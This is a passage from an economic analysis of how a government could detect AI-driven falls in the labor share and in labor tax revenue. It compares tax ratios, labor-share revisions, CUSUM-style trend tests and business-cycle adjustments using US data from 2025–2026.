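| 5 | 313 | 3.9 |
| 15 | 343 | 3.6 |

If receipts would have grown by 5 percent under the old law, the ratio would not have moved. If they would have grown by 15 percent, about as fast as profit per unit rose in nonfinancial corporations over the year to the second quarter, the ratio would have fallen, meaning a shift toward capital. The 5 percent figure is probably more accurate for these months, because profits grew little in 2025 and much of the tax companies paid between October and May was on 2025 income. In both cases, the correction removes the apparent shift toward labor.

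The committee estimates a provision's cost before companies respond to it. If they buy far more equipment than the committee expected, the provision costs more than estimated, and AI makes this problem worse. The corrected series would still show a fall in corporate receipts, which the analyst could mistake for a change in the economy.

A second method, which checks the first, compares actual receipts with CBO's projections from February 2026. Those projections already include the reconciliation act, so any gap must come from something else, such as an error in estimating the act's cost or a change in the economy. CBO reported in May that, through April, withheld taxes were close to the projection and corporate taxes were somewhat smaller. Customs receipts were also lower, but only because CBO had finished its projections before the Supreme Court's ruling. CBO expects the reasons for the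 gaps in income and corporate taxes to become clearer over the next two years, as more data arrive. This method would miss a decline in the labor share that the projections already assume.

The last step separates two things that receipts combine. A tax brings in its effective rate times its base, so:

payroll ÷ corporate taxes = (payroll tax rate ÷ corporate tax rate) × (compensation ÷ profit)

Suppose compensation grew by 5 percent and profit by 10 percent over the eight months compared with a year earlier. Compensation would then have fallen by about 4.5 percent relative to profit. Because the ratio of payroll to corporate tax receipts rose by 49 percent, the effective payroll tax rate would have risen by about 56 percent relative to the corporate rate. Changes in law and deductions would therefore have raised the ratio about twelve times as much as the economy lowered it.

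*After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts* (2026), a report from the left-leaning tax research group ITEP, finds that 706 large American companies paid 10.4 percent of their $1.88 trillion in US profits in federal income tax in 2025, the lowest rate in more than 40 years of ITEP's records. They paid about $200 billion less than they would have at the statutory rate of 21 percent. The sample covers only large companies, so the rate may not hold for smaller ones.

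A low corporate tax rate also increases the revenue lost when the labor share falls, and 15 points may now be too low an estimate of the US gap between labor and capital tax rates. If the rate on profits fell by five points and shareholders' own taxes did not change, the gap would widen to 20 points. A 2.5-point fall in the labor share would then reduce revenue by half a percent of output, whereas with a 15-point gap it would take a 3.3-point fall. The analyst should recalculate the gap each year, because the example above suggests that much of the corporate tax cut is temporary.

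Withheld taxes are also easier to interpret when divided by compensation and by GDI. Dividing by compensation gives the effective tax rate on pay, which changes when tax law or the distribution of pay changes. Dividing by GDI shows how much the government collects from pay relative to the whole economy, the ratio that matters to the budget. Withheld taxes grew by 4 percent in the eight months to May, but the labor share was falling, so if they only kept pace with pay, they would have shrunk relative to output.

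### The Intelligence Curse Index

One published indicator already tries to track this kind of decoupling. Finis Nostri's *Intelligence Curse Index* takes its name from the argument that revenue from AI could free states from depending on their citizens. It covers six countries from 2018 to 2024 and uses OECD data on the share of tax revenue from each source:

index = corporate tax share − individual income tax share − payroll tax share

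A higher number means less dependence on labor. The formula gives −58.8 for Germany, −54.9 for the United States, −25.2 for Ireland and −16.4 for Norway when applied to the OECD shares for 2023. Norway scores highest because of oil and gas taxes, as the index's maker points out, and Ireland's score reflects the foreign multinationals based there. Neither is related to AI, so the level of the index can't be used to judge how far a country has automated.

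The formula also has a hidden feature. Since all the shares add up to 100 percent, the three in the formula can be rewritten in terms of everything else:

index = 2 × corporate tax share + share of all other taxes − 100

"All other taxes" are mainly consumption and property taxes. If a country cut payroll taxes and raised the same money through VAT, the index would rise by one point for every point of revenue that moved, even though workers pay much of the VAT out of their wages. A new tariff would raise the index in the same way. Each point of revenue that moves from labor taxes to corporate tax raises the index by two points.

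The index's most serious error comes from its treatment of income tax. According to the maker's notes, income tax fell from 45.3 percent of US revenue in 2022 to 39.9 percent in 2023 because investors had fewer capital gains to realize after the stock market fell. The corporate tax share rose from 6.5 to 8.3 percent. Those two changes alone raised the index by 7.2 points, which implies that revenue became less dependent on labor, even though the main cause was a loss of income from capital.

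That movement is larger than the one an analyst is looking for. In the invented economy that produces 1,000 a year, a 3-point fall in the labor share would raise the index by about 5 points if all capital taxes were corporate taxes. A bad year on the stock market can therefore move the index more than a fall in the labor share large enough to strain a budget.

The index also fails on the 2026 data. Calculated from US federal receipts instead of OECD data, it fell from −77.3 in the first eight months of fiscal 2025 to −80.1 in the same months of fiscal 2026. It moved toward labor for the same reason the payroll ratio did.

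The index's notes acknowledge most of these limits. They describe it as a baseline, warn that policy shapes the tax mix as much as economic structure does, and say it is too early to expect a signal attributable to AI. That description is fair, and the index is simple enough for anyone to check. But advances in AI won't fix the formula, because laws and stock prices will keep moving the index.

A better version of the index would replace the income tax share with the part of income tax that falls on wages, which the OECD and the European Commission already estimate, and count consumption taxes separately. It would also report effective tax rates beside the shares, so readers could see whether the law or the economy had changed. The index would appear more than a year late, so it could not provide the first warning, but it could be used to test an earlier warning based on withheld taxes and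 the labor share.

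## How noisy the series are and how long detection takes

The labor share and withheld taxes can both move when nothing lasting has happened. Statistical agencies revise their figures, the labor share rises and falls from quarter to quarter, and over several years it can drift by a percentage point or more by chance. An analyst needs to know the usual size of these movements to estimate how long detection will take. A fast fall in the labor share takes about one to two and a half years to confirm. A slow one can take from three years to more than ten, depending on the type of noise.

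### Revisions

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes its first estimate of a quarter's labor share within 40 days. It revises that estimate about 30 days later, and again about 60 days after that. Annual updates to the national accounts change the previous five years of output, and comprehensive updates reach back ten years, according to *Office of Productivity and Technology*, a page of the BLS methods handbook. New employment data change five years of hours each March.

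The next table shows the vintages (published versions) of the BLS labor share for four recent quarters. Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the jobs website Indeed, reported the first figure for early 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported the revision.

| Month of release, 2026 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 53.8 | | | |
| May | | 54.1 | | |
| June | | 53.7 | | |
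| August | | | 52.9 | |
| September | | | 52.8 | |
| November | about 54.1 | about 54.0 | about 53.4 | 53.0 |
| December | | | about 53.2 | 52.7 |

The approximate November figures come from scaling the index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) so that the third quarter equals the published 53.0 percent. The December estimate for the second quarter accounts for a later downward revision to hourly pay. The changes between vintages range from 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points. Revisions lowered the share for early 2026 by 0.4 points, then reversed most of that drop.

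Most of that 0.4-point cut came from a revision to the last quarter of 2025. In June, BLS lowered its estimate of growth in unit labor costs from 4.6 to 2.1 percent for that quarter and from 2.3 to 1.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026. These are annual rates, so the first revision lowered the level of unit labor costs by about 0.6 percent and the second by about 0.1 percent. Together they lowered it by about 0.7 percent, which reduces a 54 percent labor share by about 0.4 points.

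Comparisons of the labor share between quarters have to use figures from the same data vintage, because revisions can reverse the direction of a change. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published a headline labor share of 52.8 percent in September and 53.0 percent in November, which together suggest a rise. In the November vintage, however, the previous quarter's share was about 53.4 percent, so the share had fallen. This is why the Bureau could call 53.0 percent a record low two months after publishing 52.8 percent.

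Growth rates for a single quarter change much more.

| Quarter | Growth in unit labor costs, percent at an annual rate, in order of publication |
|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | −1.9, −1.8, 1.0, 0.1 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.8, 4.4, 4.6, 2.1 |
| Q1 2026 | 2.3, 1.8, 1.3 |
| Q2 2026 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.9, 0.9 |

In its March release, the Bureau of Labor Statistics still showed a 1.8 percent fall for the third quarter of 2025, but in August it showed a 1.0 percent rise. CME Group's *US* (2026), a summary of economic data for traders, records an intermediate revision from 4.4 to 4.6 percent for the fourth quarter.

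BLS reports that about 80 percent of the time, the second revision of quarterly productivity growth differs from the first estimate by between −1.0 and +1.3 percentage points. One point of annualized growth changes the level of productivity by about a quarter of a percent and the labor share by about 0.13 points, so revisions in this range move the labor share by less than 0.2 points in either direction. Revisions in 2026 have moved it by more than that because the range excludes revisions to pay and the annual updates. The December cut to unit labor costs for the second quarter, for example, came entirely from pay.

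The range also measures only how much BLS revises the figures, not how wrong they are, because an error that no later source corrects never leads to a revision. BLS can't calculate an ordinary margin of error because it combines surveys, tax records and estimates.

### Ordinary quarterly movement

Even if it were measured perfectly, the labor share would fall unevenly because companies hire ahead of demand, bonuses cluster in some quarters, and prices can jump before wages do, as they did in the spring of 2026.

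*Will the true labor share stand up?* (Mućk, McAdam and Growiec, 2015) measures this movement for several definitions of the US labor share from 1947 to 2013. It reports the standard deviation of each series around a smooth trend, and about two thirds of quarters fall within one standard deviation of that trend. For the BLS share, the standard deviation was 1.1 percent of the share's level, or about 0.6 percentage points at today's level. For compensation divided by GDP, which closely resembles the share of GDI, it was 0.8 percent, or about 0.4 points.

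Their estimates also show that gaps from trend tend to persist. The correlation between one quarter's gap and the next was about 0.66 for the BLS share and 0.67 for compensation over GDP. If the share is 1 point below trend now, an analyst should expect it to be about 0.7 points below next quarter, even if the trend has not changed. Four low quarters in a row are therefore much weaker evidence of a change than four independent readings would be.

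In *Endogenous Labor Share Cycles*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk repeated the exercise with data up to 2015 and a measure that divides self-employment income between labor and capital. They found a spread of 0.785 percent and a correlation of 0.74. The short-run behavior of the labor share depends little on how economists define it, so estimates for one measure are a fair guide to another.

Mućk and colleagues found that the typical quarterly shock grew through the 1970s and early 1980s, shrank, and then grew again around the 2001 recession. A test calibrated on a calm decade will therefore produce too many alarms in a turbulent one.

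The calculations below assume a spread of 0.5 points, which lies between the two estimates, and a correlation of 0.8 between neighboring quarters. This correlation is higher than the published ones because the researchers removed a smooth trend that bends to follow the data and absorbs some of the persistence. Around a straight line, which analysts usually fit, the correlation was 0.91 for the BLS share and 0.94 for Growiec and colleagues' measure.

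### Slow drift

With a correlation that close to 1, the labor share may have no fixed level to return to. Each quarter's change would then be a new shock that stays in the series permanently, making the series what statisticians call a random walk.

Growiec and colleagues found some evidence that the labor share behaves like a random walk. The quarterly changes in their series had a spread of about 0.6 percent, or 0.3 percentage points at today's level, and one quarter's change barely helped predict the next. Most of their tests could not rule out a random walk. The labor share cannot follow one forever, because it has to stay between 0 and 100 percent, but that limit hardly matters over five or ten years.

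The spread of the total random change grows with the square root of time. With a spread of 0.3 points a quarter, the total over 20 quarters has a spread of 0.3 × √20, or 1.3 points. If the share also declines by its historical 0.15 points a year, it loses 0.75 points in five years, and a 3-point fall requires only another 2.25 points of random decline. That would happen in about one five-year window in 20.

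The BLS share is noisier than the GDI share. Mućk and colleagues' figures imply that its quarterly changes have a spread of about 0.5 points, which would produce a 3-point fall in about one five-year window in six. A 3-point fall within five years is therefore a reasonable alarm for the GDI share but a poor one for the BLS share.

Other countries have the same problem. In Finland and France, swings lasting 8 to 50 years account for at least 65 percent of the labor share's variation around a straight line, and in Britain for about 45 percent. With only ten years of data, such a swing looks like a trend. US measures of the labor share also agree less about these long swings than about quarterly movements.

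### How long a trend takes to show

The simplest test for a real decline is to fit a straight line through the quarterly figures and ask whether its slope is large compared with its standard error, the typical error in the estimated slope. If the quarterly deviations from the line are independent, then for n quarters:

standard error of slope = spread × √(12 ÷ (n³ − n))

Because of the n³, the standard error shrinks quickly as quarters accumulate. If the labor share falls by 0.5 points a year, or 0.125 points a quarter, and the spread is 0.5 points, the standard error after 11 quarters is 0.048, and the slope is 2.6 times as large. After 12 quarters the standard error is 0.042, and the slope is 3.0 times as large.

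A common standard treats a decline as detectable once its true slope reaches 2.8 standard errors. If the analyst flags a trend when the estimated slope passes 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance 5 percent of the time, a decline of that size will be flagged 80 percent of the time. By that standard, detection takes 12 quarters.

Detection takes longer when errors are correlated across quarters. A rule of thumb is to multiply the standard error by √((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), where r is the correlation between neighboring quarters. When r is 0.8, the multiplier is 3 and the delay becomes 24 quarters. This rule overstates the error in short samples, and a calculation using all the correlations between quarters gives a delay of 18 quarters. That calculation assumes the analyst knows the spread and the correlation in advance, so 18 to 24 quarters is a sensible planning range.

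If the labor share follows a random walk, the best estimate of the decline is the average quarterly change, whose standard error is 0.3 ÷ √n. The table compares all four calculations.

| Fall in labor share per year | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.8, full calculation | Correlation of 0.8, rule of thumb | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 12 quarters | 18 | 24 | 46 |
| 1 point | 8 | 9 | 16 | 12 |
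| 2 points | 5 | 4 | 10 | 3 |

If the labor share falls by 2 points a year, the choice of model matters little, and every calculation puts detection within two and a half years. Correlated errors can even speed up detection over such short periods, because similar errors shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope much. If the share falls by 0.5 points a year, the estimates range from 3 years to more than 11. More careful handling of the data won't narrow that range, because it comes from not knowing how the labor share behaves over decades.

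A decline of 0.5 points a year reaches the 3-point budget threshold after 24 quarters, so under the rule of thumb the analyst would confirm it just as it became a serious fiscal problem. A decline of 2 points a year reaches the threshold in six quarters, and the test might confirm the decline before or after that.

The labor share already falls by about 0.15 points a year, so an analyst looking for evidence of a change has to detect the smaller excess of 0.35 points a year, which takes 15 quarters instead of 12. Revisions add noise, which raises the 12 quarters to 14 if the revisions have a spread of 0.35 points and are independent from quarter to quarter. The figures also arrive one to two months after the last quarter ends.

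### Testing every quarter

All of these delays assume that the analyst knows when the decline began. In practice nobody does, and the analyst has to decide every quarter whether something has changed. Factory engineers faced the same problem when they had to notice that a machine had slipped out of adjustment, and they solved it with a cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. For the labor share, it works like this:

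1. Choose an allowance, a fall per quarter that the test will ignore. An allowance of 0.25 points, or 1 point a year, lies about halfway between no decline and a decline of 2 points a year.
2. Each quarter, take the fall in the labor share and subtract the allowance.
3. Add the result to a running sum.
4. If the sum drops below zero, set it back to zero, so that a good year cannot cancel a later decline.
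5. Sound the alarm when the sum passes a chosen level, such as 0.75 points.

The next table applies these steps to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) share, using the November vintage and the agency's December changes to the last two quarters.

| Quarter | Labor share, percent | Fall | Fall minus allowance | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 53.9 | | | 0 |
| Q4 2025 | 54.1 | −0.2 | −0.45 | 0 |
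| Q1 2026 | 54.0 | 0.1 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Q2 2026 | 53.2 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Q3 2026 | 52.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The sum passes 0.75 in the third quarter of 2026, which triggers the test's alarm. With the figures BLS had published a month earlier, the sum would have reached only 0.50, so the revision alone caused the alarm.

The allowance and alarm level set the balance between false alarms and delay. The averages below assume that quarterly changes are independent and bell-shaped with a spread of 0.3 points, and that the share normally falls by 0.15 points a year.

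| Allowance, points | Alarm level, points | Average time between false alarms | Delay, 2-point yearly fall | Delay, 1-point yearly fall | Delay, 0.5-point yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 13 years | 3 quarters | 8 quarters | 21 quarters |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 43 years | 4 | 13 | 49 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 144 years | 5 | 20 | 109 |
| 0.08 | 2.10 | 42 years | 6 | 13 | 34 |

Raising the alarm level from 0.5 to 1.0 makes false alarms 11 times rarer. It delays detection by only two quarters if the decline is fast, but by 22 years if it is slow. The test in the last row has a smaller allowance and a higher alarm level. It produces false alarms about as often as the test in the second row and detects a fast decline two quarters later, but it detects a slow one almost four years sooner. A government that does not know how fast a decline will be should prefer it.

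The 2026 alarm is weaker evidence than these figures suggest, because quarterly changes in the BLS share vary by 0.5 points instead of 0.3. With that much variation, an allowance of 0.25 and an alarm level of 0.75 would produce a false alarm every four or five years. The alarm is only a reason to look more closely at the other series.

### Counting false alarms

Repeated testing raises the trend test's chance of a false alarm, a problem that CUSUM avoids. If each quarterly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in five years would be 64 percent if the 20 tests were independent. Successive tests share most of their data, which lowers the figure, but an analyst who keeps testing forever is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

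The econometricians Chu, Stinchcombe and White proposed a solution in the 1990s. Their method estimates the usual behavior of the series from a period that the analyst accepts as normal, then compares each new observation with that behavior. It raises an alarm when the deviation crosses a boundary, which widens just fast enough to keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5 percent, however long the analyst watches.

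CUSUM controls the average time between false alarms, and given enough time it will always produce one. But it detects a decline that starts in year 20 as quickly as one that starts in year 1, while a widening boundary makes later declines harder to detect. A budget office that can investigate an alarm with little effort should use CUSUM. The widening boundary suits a rule that would trigger a tax change automatically, because a false alarm would then do more harm.

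Choosing a normal period as the baseline is also difficult. If the analyst starts in 2021, when the pandemic recovery distorted the figures, every later quarter looks unusual.

The economists Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart took a different approach in the 1990s to judge warnings of currency crises. For each indicator they counted the signals that came before a crisis and the signals that did not, and then calculated a ratio:

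noise-to-signal ratio = share of normal periods with a signal ÷ share of pre-crisis periods with a signal

An indicator that signals at random has a noise-to-signal ratio of 1, and a lower ratio is better. Suppose an indicator signals in 12 of the 20 quarters before a crisis and in 8 of 80 normal quarters. Its ratio is 10 percent divided by 60 percent, or 0.17. A more sensitive indicator might signal in 18 of the 20 quarters before the crisis, but if it also signals in 40 of the 80 normal quarters, its ratio is 0.56.

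The same calculation applies to the CUSUM test with an allowance of 0.25 and an alarm level of 0.75. Over any two years, the test has roughly a 4 percent chance of a false alarm. In that time it would almost certainly detect a decline of 2 points a year, so the ratio of the false-alarm chance to the detection chance is about 0.04. It would detect a decline of 0.5 points a year only about one time in seven, which raises the ratio to about 0.3.

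Those figures come from assumptions about the noise, not from observed cases. Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart had dozens of currency crises to study, but no modern state has yet seen its revenue decouple from labor because of automation. The nearest US precedent is the fall in the labor share after the 2001 recession, which Mućk and colleagues found in every measure they studied. With one episode, we can check whether a test would have detected it, but we can't estimate how often the test would work.

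### Which series are quietest

The size of the noise means little without the size of the change a real shift would cause, so the table compares the two for a 3-point fall in the labor share. For the tax series, the comparison uses the invented economy that produces 1,000 a year.

| Series | First figure appears | Change caused by a 3-point fall | Noise | Noise divided by change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
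| Compensation share of GDI | 8 weeks after the quarter | −3 points | 0.4 points | 0.1 |
| Withheld taxes over 12 months, relative to GDI | 8 weeks after the quarter (the taxes alone, next business day) | −6 percent | about 1 percent | 0.2 |
| BLS labor share | Within 40 days | −3 points | 0.6 points | 0.2 |
| Growth in unit labor costs over four quarters | Within 40 days | −1.1 points a year | 0.8 points | 0.7 |
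| Intelligence Curse Index | More than a year | +5 points | 7.2 points | 1.4 |
| Labor taxes as a share of tax revenue | About a year | −2.4 points | 5.4 points | 2.3 |
| Growth in unit labor costs, one quarter | Within 40 days | −1.1 points a year | 2.8 points | 2.5 |
| Payroll taxes divided by corporate taxes | About 10 days after the month | −12 percent | +49 percent | 4 |

The ranking is rough. The noise figures for the two labor shares are spreads that researchers estimated from more than 60 years of data, while those for unit labor costs come from only ten quarters of business-sector data in the August release. For the last tax ratio, the share of labor taxes and the Intelligence Curse Index, the table uses a single large swing in recent years because no long record exists. The figure for withheld taxes reflects paydays shifting between months, which can change one month's receipts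 by 10 percent but a 12-month sum by less than 1 percent. It leaves out changes in tax law, and a cut in withholding rates could easily have a larger effect. The rows for unit labor costs assume that the 3-point fall takes five years.

The differences between the top and bottom rows are large enough to hold despite these weaknesses. The monthly tax ratio is available quickly, but a change in law moved it four times as far as a serious shift from labor to capital would. A single quarter's growth in unit labor costs, which often makes headlines, is nearly as noisy. Measuring that growth over four quarters reduces the noise by almost 75%, and the only drawback is a longer wait.

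Among the quiet series, low noise matters more than early release. The BLS labor share comes out about two weeks before the GDI share, but it varies more. By the simplest calculation, confirming a fall of 0.5 points a year takes 13 quarters with the BLS share and 10 with the GDI share, so choosing the BLS share for its earlier release would delay detection by about nine months.

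## Ruling out the business cycle

A labor share that falls for several years may reflect the business cycle rather than technology. Pay, profits and taxes change at different speeds as the economy alternates between expansions, when output grows, and recessions, when it shrinks. One full cycle can last a decade.

### Pay and profits over a cycle

When sales drop, companies keep most of their staff, rarely cut wages, and still owe rent and interest, so most of the lost revenue comes out of profits. When sales recover, the same staff can produce more, and profits rebound before employers hire or raise pay. Pay catches up late in the expansion, when workers become scarce.

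The invented economy that produces 1,000 a year might go through a cycle like this:

| Stage | Output | Labor income | Capital income | Labor share, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60.0 |
| Recession | 960 | 594 | 366 | 61.9 |
| Early recovery | 1,020 | 606 | 414 | 59.4 |
| Late expansion | 1,040 | 624 | 416 | 60.0 |

Output falls by 4 percent in the recession, but pay falls by only 1 percent and capital income by 8.5 percent. Capital income includes depreciation, so if depreciation stays at 160, profit falls even further, from 240 to 206, or 14 percent. An analyst who started measuring in the recession would see the labor share fall by 2.5 points, most of the way to the 3-point threshold, even though the share ends the cycle where it began.

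Liberty Street Economics finds that before 2000, the US labor share rose in recessions, fell through recoveries and rose again later in expansions. After the recessions of 2001 and 2008, it fell more steeply in the expansions and did not meaningfully rebound.

Labor's share of income can rise substantially late in an expansion. In 2019 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that focuses on workers, estimated that each additional year of a labor market as tight as that year's would add nearly 1.5 points to the share. Two such years would nearly cancel a 3-point fall. The institute therefore considers it too simple to say that labor's share moves opposite to the economy, since it can rise in both recessions and long booms.

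### Taxes over a cycle

To measure how the business cycle affects taxes, economists first estimate potential output, what the economy would produce at normal levels of employment and factory use. The output gap is the difference between actual and potential output, as a percentage of potential. A tax's elasticity is the percentage change in its revenue when output rises by 1 percent relative to potential.

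*Adjusting Fiscal Balances for the Business Cycle* (Price, Dang and Botev, 2015) calculates tax elasticities for the OECD in two steps, estimating how much each tax changes with its base and how much the base changes with output. In the US, total wages change by 1.18 percent for each 1 percent change in output. Income tax on wages changes by 1.65 percent for each 1 percent change in wages because its rates are progressive, so its elasticity to output is 1.95. Payroll taxes change by 0.85 percent for the same change in wages because of the Social Security ceiling, so their elasticity to output is 1.00.

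The last column of the table shows how output 2 percent below potential affects a government that would otherwise collect 1,000. The revenue shares are averages for all levels of US government from 2002 to 2011.

| Source of revenue | Elasticity, US | Elasticity, OECD average | Share of US revenue, percent | Change in revenue, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual income tax | 2.08 | 1.77 | 28.7 | −11.9 |
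| Payroll taxes | 1.00 | 0.71 | 21.1 | −4.2 |
| Corporate income tax | 1.95 | 2.11 | 7.7 | −3.0 |
| Sales taxes and other indirect taxes | 1.00 | 1.08 | 22.4 | −4.5 |
| Everything else | 0 | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Total | 1.18 | 1.05 | 100 | −23.6 |

In a downturn that lowers output by 2 percent, revenue falls by 2.4 percent, so its share of GDP falls only from 31.6 to 31.5 percent. The deficit grows by about 1 percent of GDP, mainly because spending stays high while output shrinks. At these elasticities, output would have to be almost 9 percent below potential before the cycle alone lowered revenue's share of GDP by half a percentage point, the threshold for a serious loss.

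Withheld taxes have an elasticity of about 1.5 with respect to output. When output is two percent below potential, they therefore fall by about 3 percent, or 1 percent relative to output. A 3-point fall in the labor share lowers them by 6 percent relative to output.

An analyst can remove the effect of the cycle from any tax with the OECD's formula:

adjusted tax = actual tax × (potential output ÷ actual output)^elasticity

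In the example, the income tax raises 274.7 instead of 286.6. Multiplying 274.7 by (1 ÷ 0.98)^2.08 gives 286.5, which recovers nearly all of the loss.

The formula works less well in a severe recession. In 2009 the US deficit was 12.8 percent of GDP, and Price and colleagues' adjustment reduces it only to 10.4 percent. The adjusted deficit had been 5.0 percent in 2007, and much of the increase came from deliberate tax cuts and spending to fight the recession. Some of it probably reflects lost tax on capital gains, which the method does not model separately because gains follow share and house prices more than output. Treating the whole adjusted deficit as structural would have greatly overstated the lasting damage.

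The elasticities are also uncertain. The OECD's earlier estimates, from 2005, implied that a two-point gap would widen the US deficit by about 0.7 percent of GDP instead of 1.0.

### What follows a jump in productivity

*Redistributive shocks and productivity shocks* (Ríos-Rull and Santaeulalia-Llopis, 2010) finds that when productivity jumps, the labor share falls at once, then rises above its average and stays there for years, a pattern economists call overshooting. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Labor of a Renaissance Man* (2008) reports the size of these movements from an earlier version of the work, which used US data from 1954 to 2004. The share first drops by just over 0.2 percent of its level, or about 0.1 percentage points today. It passes its average after six quarters, peaks 0.27 percent above it after about 20 quarters, and then declines slowly.

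Employment explains most of the labor share's overshooting, because it keeps growing for years after the jump while wages and hours per worker respond less. Choi and Ríos-Rull first tried to reproduce this with a model in which workers search for jobs and bargain over pay, but its labor share never overshot. They later had more success in *Labour Share and Productivity Dynamics* (2021), which assumes that a plant's technology cannot change after the plant is built, that new technology mostly benefits new plants, and that employers compete for workers. Companies then have to build and staff new plants to use the technology.

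If the jump in output per hour in the third quarter of 2026 followed this pattern, the labor share would return to its average by early 2028 and peak in 2031. The record low may therefore not be permanent, but the pattern accounts for little of the fall. The labor share fell about five times as far in that quarter as the usual initial drop, and about ten times as far over the year. Productivity growth over the whole year was ordinary, close to the Bureau of Labor Statistics averages of 2.3 percent a year since late 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947.

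Most of the data behind the overshooting result also come from before 2000, when the labor share still rebounded late in expansions. A pattern that depends on strong hiring may not hold when companies can expand output by buying software instead.

Productivity gains can reverse. Williams (2026) uses San Francisco Fed data in *A Quick Caution in the Productivity Data* to argue that recent growth came partly from using workers and machines more intensively. A factory that adds a shift, for example, gets more output from the same equipment, but it can do so only once or twice. Such gains are typical after recessions and eventually run out. Williams published the note in May, so it can't show what caused the third-quarter jump.

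### Adjusting the labor share

The simplest way to adjust the labor share for the business cycle is to compare the same point in different cycles. Liberty Street Economics lines up cycles by the number of quarters since unemployment was lowest. By its measure, the share in June 2026 was 1.6 points below its level before the pandemic. The share has fallen about 1.3 points further since the first quarter, for a total drop of nearly 3 points from the pre-pandemic level. This comparison is fairer than one that starts in 2020 or 2021 because 2019 was also late in an expansion.

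A regression uses every quarter instead of a few matching ones. The analyst estimates how the labor share usually moves with the output gap and looks at what remains:

labor share = a + b × gap + c × change in gap + d × time + error

The coefficient d is the underlying decline per quarter. The equation has to include the change in the gap because you can't tell a recession from a recovery by the gap alone. If potential output in the invented economy grows to 1,030 by the early recovery, output is below potential in both phases, but the labor share is above 60 percent in the recession and below 60 percent in the recovery.

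Even the sign of b is uncertain. Price and colleagues' US estimates imply that wages fall faster than output in a slump, which lowers the labor share. Their OECD average of 0.77 percent for wages implies that the labor share rises. The US result may reflect their sample, 1990 to 2013, which covers the two expansions in which the share did not recover. Either way, a two-point gap moves a labor share of 60 percent by only 0.2 to 0.3 points.

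Unemployment can replace the output gap in the regression, which avoids having to estimate potential output. But if AI puts people out of work, unemployment rises as the labor share falls, and the regression would count some of the decline caused by automation as an effect of a weak economy.

The strictest requirement is that the fall persist through a full cycle. Liberty Street Economics compares four pre-pandemic US cycles, which lasted between 7 and 12 years from one low in unemployment to the next. A government that waited that long would have little time left to replace the lost revenue.

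### Why real-time estimates of the output gap mislead

Estimates of the output gap are least reliable for the most recent quarters, the ones an analyst needs. In *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, Orphanides and van Norden (2001) applied eight standard methods to US data as they stood in each quarter from 1965 to 1997 and compared the results with estimates made in hindsight. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself. For five of the eight methods, the first estimate had the wrong sign more than 40 percent of the time, showing a weak economy where the later figures showed a strong one, or the reverse.

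Most of the error in early estimates of the output gap came from estimating the trend in output, which becomes clear only after several more years of data. Better initial data would therefore not solve the problem. In the 1975 recession, for example, a simple trend line first put output far below potential, but the same method later put it roughly at potential. Adding inflation data did not make the estimates more reliable.

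The Federal Reserve's staff, who use more information and judgment, did little better at estimating the output gap in the 1980s and early 1990s. They typically revised their estimates by 2.8 percent of output, while the gap itself typically varied by 2.4 percent. *The Federal Reserve's output gap*, a later study, finds that the staff no longer consistently underestimate the gap, but that their revisions are still as large as the gap.

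This matters especially if AI is raising productivity. Suppose AI lifts potential output by 2 percent. A method still based on the old trend would show output 2 percent above potential, which looks like a temporary boom. An analyst might then wait for the boom to end while income kept shifting away from workers.

Errors in the output gap also lengthen the detection delay. With the OECD's average elasticity for wages, an error of 2.8 points in the gap moves the adjusted labor share by about 0.4 points. Combined with ordinary noise, which has a spread of 0.5 points, this raises the total spread to about 0.6. If both kinds of error have a correlation of 0.8 from one quarter to the next, confirming a decline of 0.5 points a year takes about 28 quarters instead of 24. The delay could be longer, because Orphanides and van Norden found correlations of 0.80 to 0.96 in revisions to gap estimates.

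It is also hard to tell in real time how far along an expansion is. Around the business cycle peaks between 1966 and 1997, all eight methods underestimated the output gap, seven of them by more than 1.5 percent of output on average. An economy near its peak therefore looked as if it had more room to grow than it did.

### Two test episodes

The first episode runs from 2001 to 2014. In the early years, the fall in the labor share looked normal for a recovery, and an analyst who waited for a full cycle could not have confirmed until about 2007 that the share had not rebounded. The next fall was sharper. In late 2018 the share was still about 4 points below its peak before the 2008 recession, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Since the share was fairly stable in the 2010s, most of that fall probably came within a few years of the recession, fast enough to trigger a test for a 3-point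 fall in five years.

That alarm would have been partly right, because labor's share of income recovered almost half of its loss. CEPR's *Declining Labor Shares of GDP*, a think tank article from November 2019, shows labor regaining 2.4 points of net domestic income in four and a half years, which left its share 2.7 points below the 1979 level.

CEPR expected labor's share to keep recovering whether or not the expansion lasted, because wages would rise if it did and profits would fall if it didn't. The share did jump when the pandemic began, but gross measures of it have since reached record lows, so the cycle did not produce a lasting recovery.

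The second episode, from 2020 to 2022, would have been a more misleading alarm. The labor share rose sharply at the start of the pandemic and then fell back, with compensation's share of GDI dropping by 1.3 percentage points in 2022. The decline then slowed to less than 0.3 points a year, much closer to its historical rate, so an analyst who extrapolated the 2022 drop would have predicted a share about 3 points too low for 2025.

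In June 2026, Liberty Street Economics concluded that the share's path since the pandemic broadly matched earlier recoveries, and suggested that the share might need a longer expansion to rise again. That was a reasonable reading at the time, but the share has fallen further since.

### Patterns that a cycle cannot produce

A business cycle can produce weak hiring, rising profits and a falling labor share together, but normally only early in a recovery. The table compares the usual stages with the latest US figures.

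| | Recession | Early recovery | Late expansion | US, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Job losses | Weak | Strong | Hours worked up 0.2 percent over the year |
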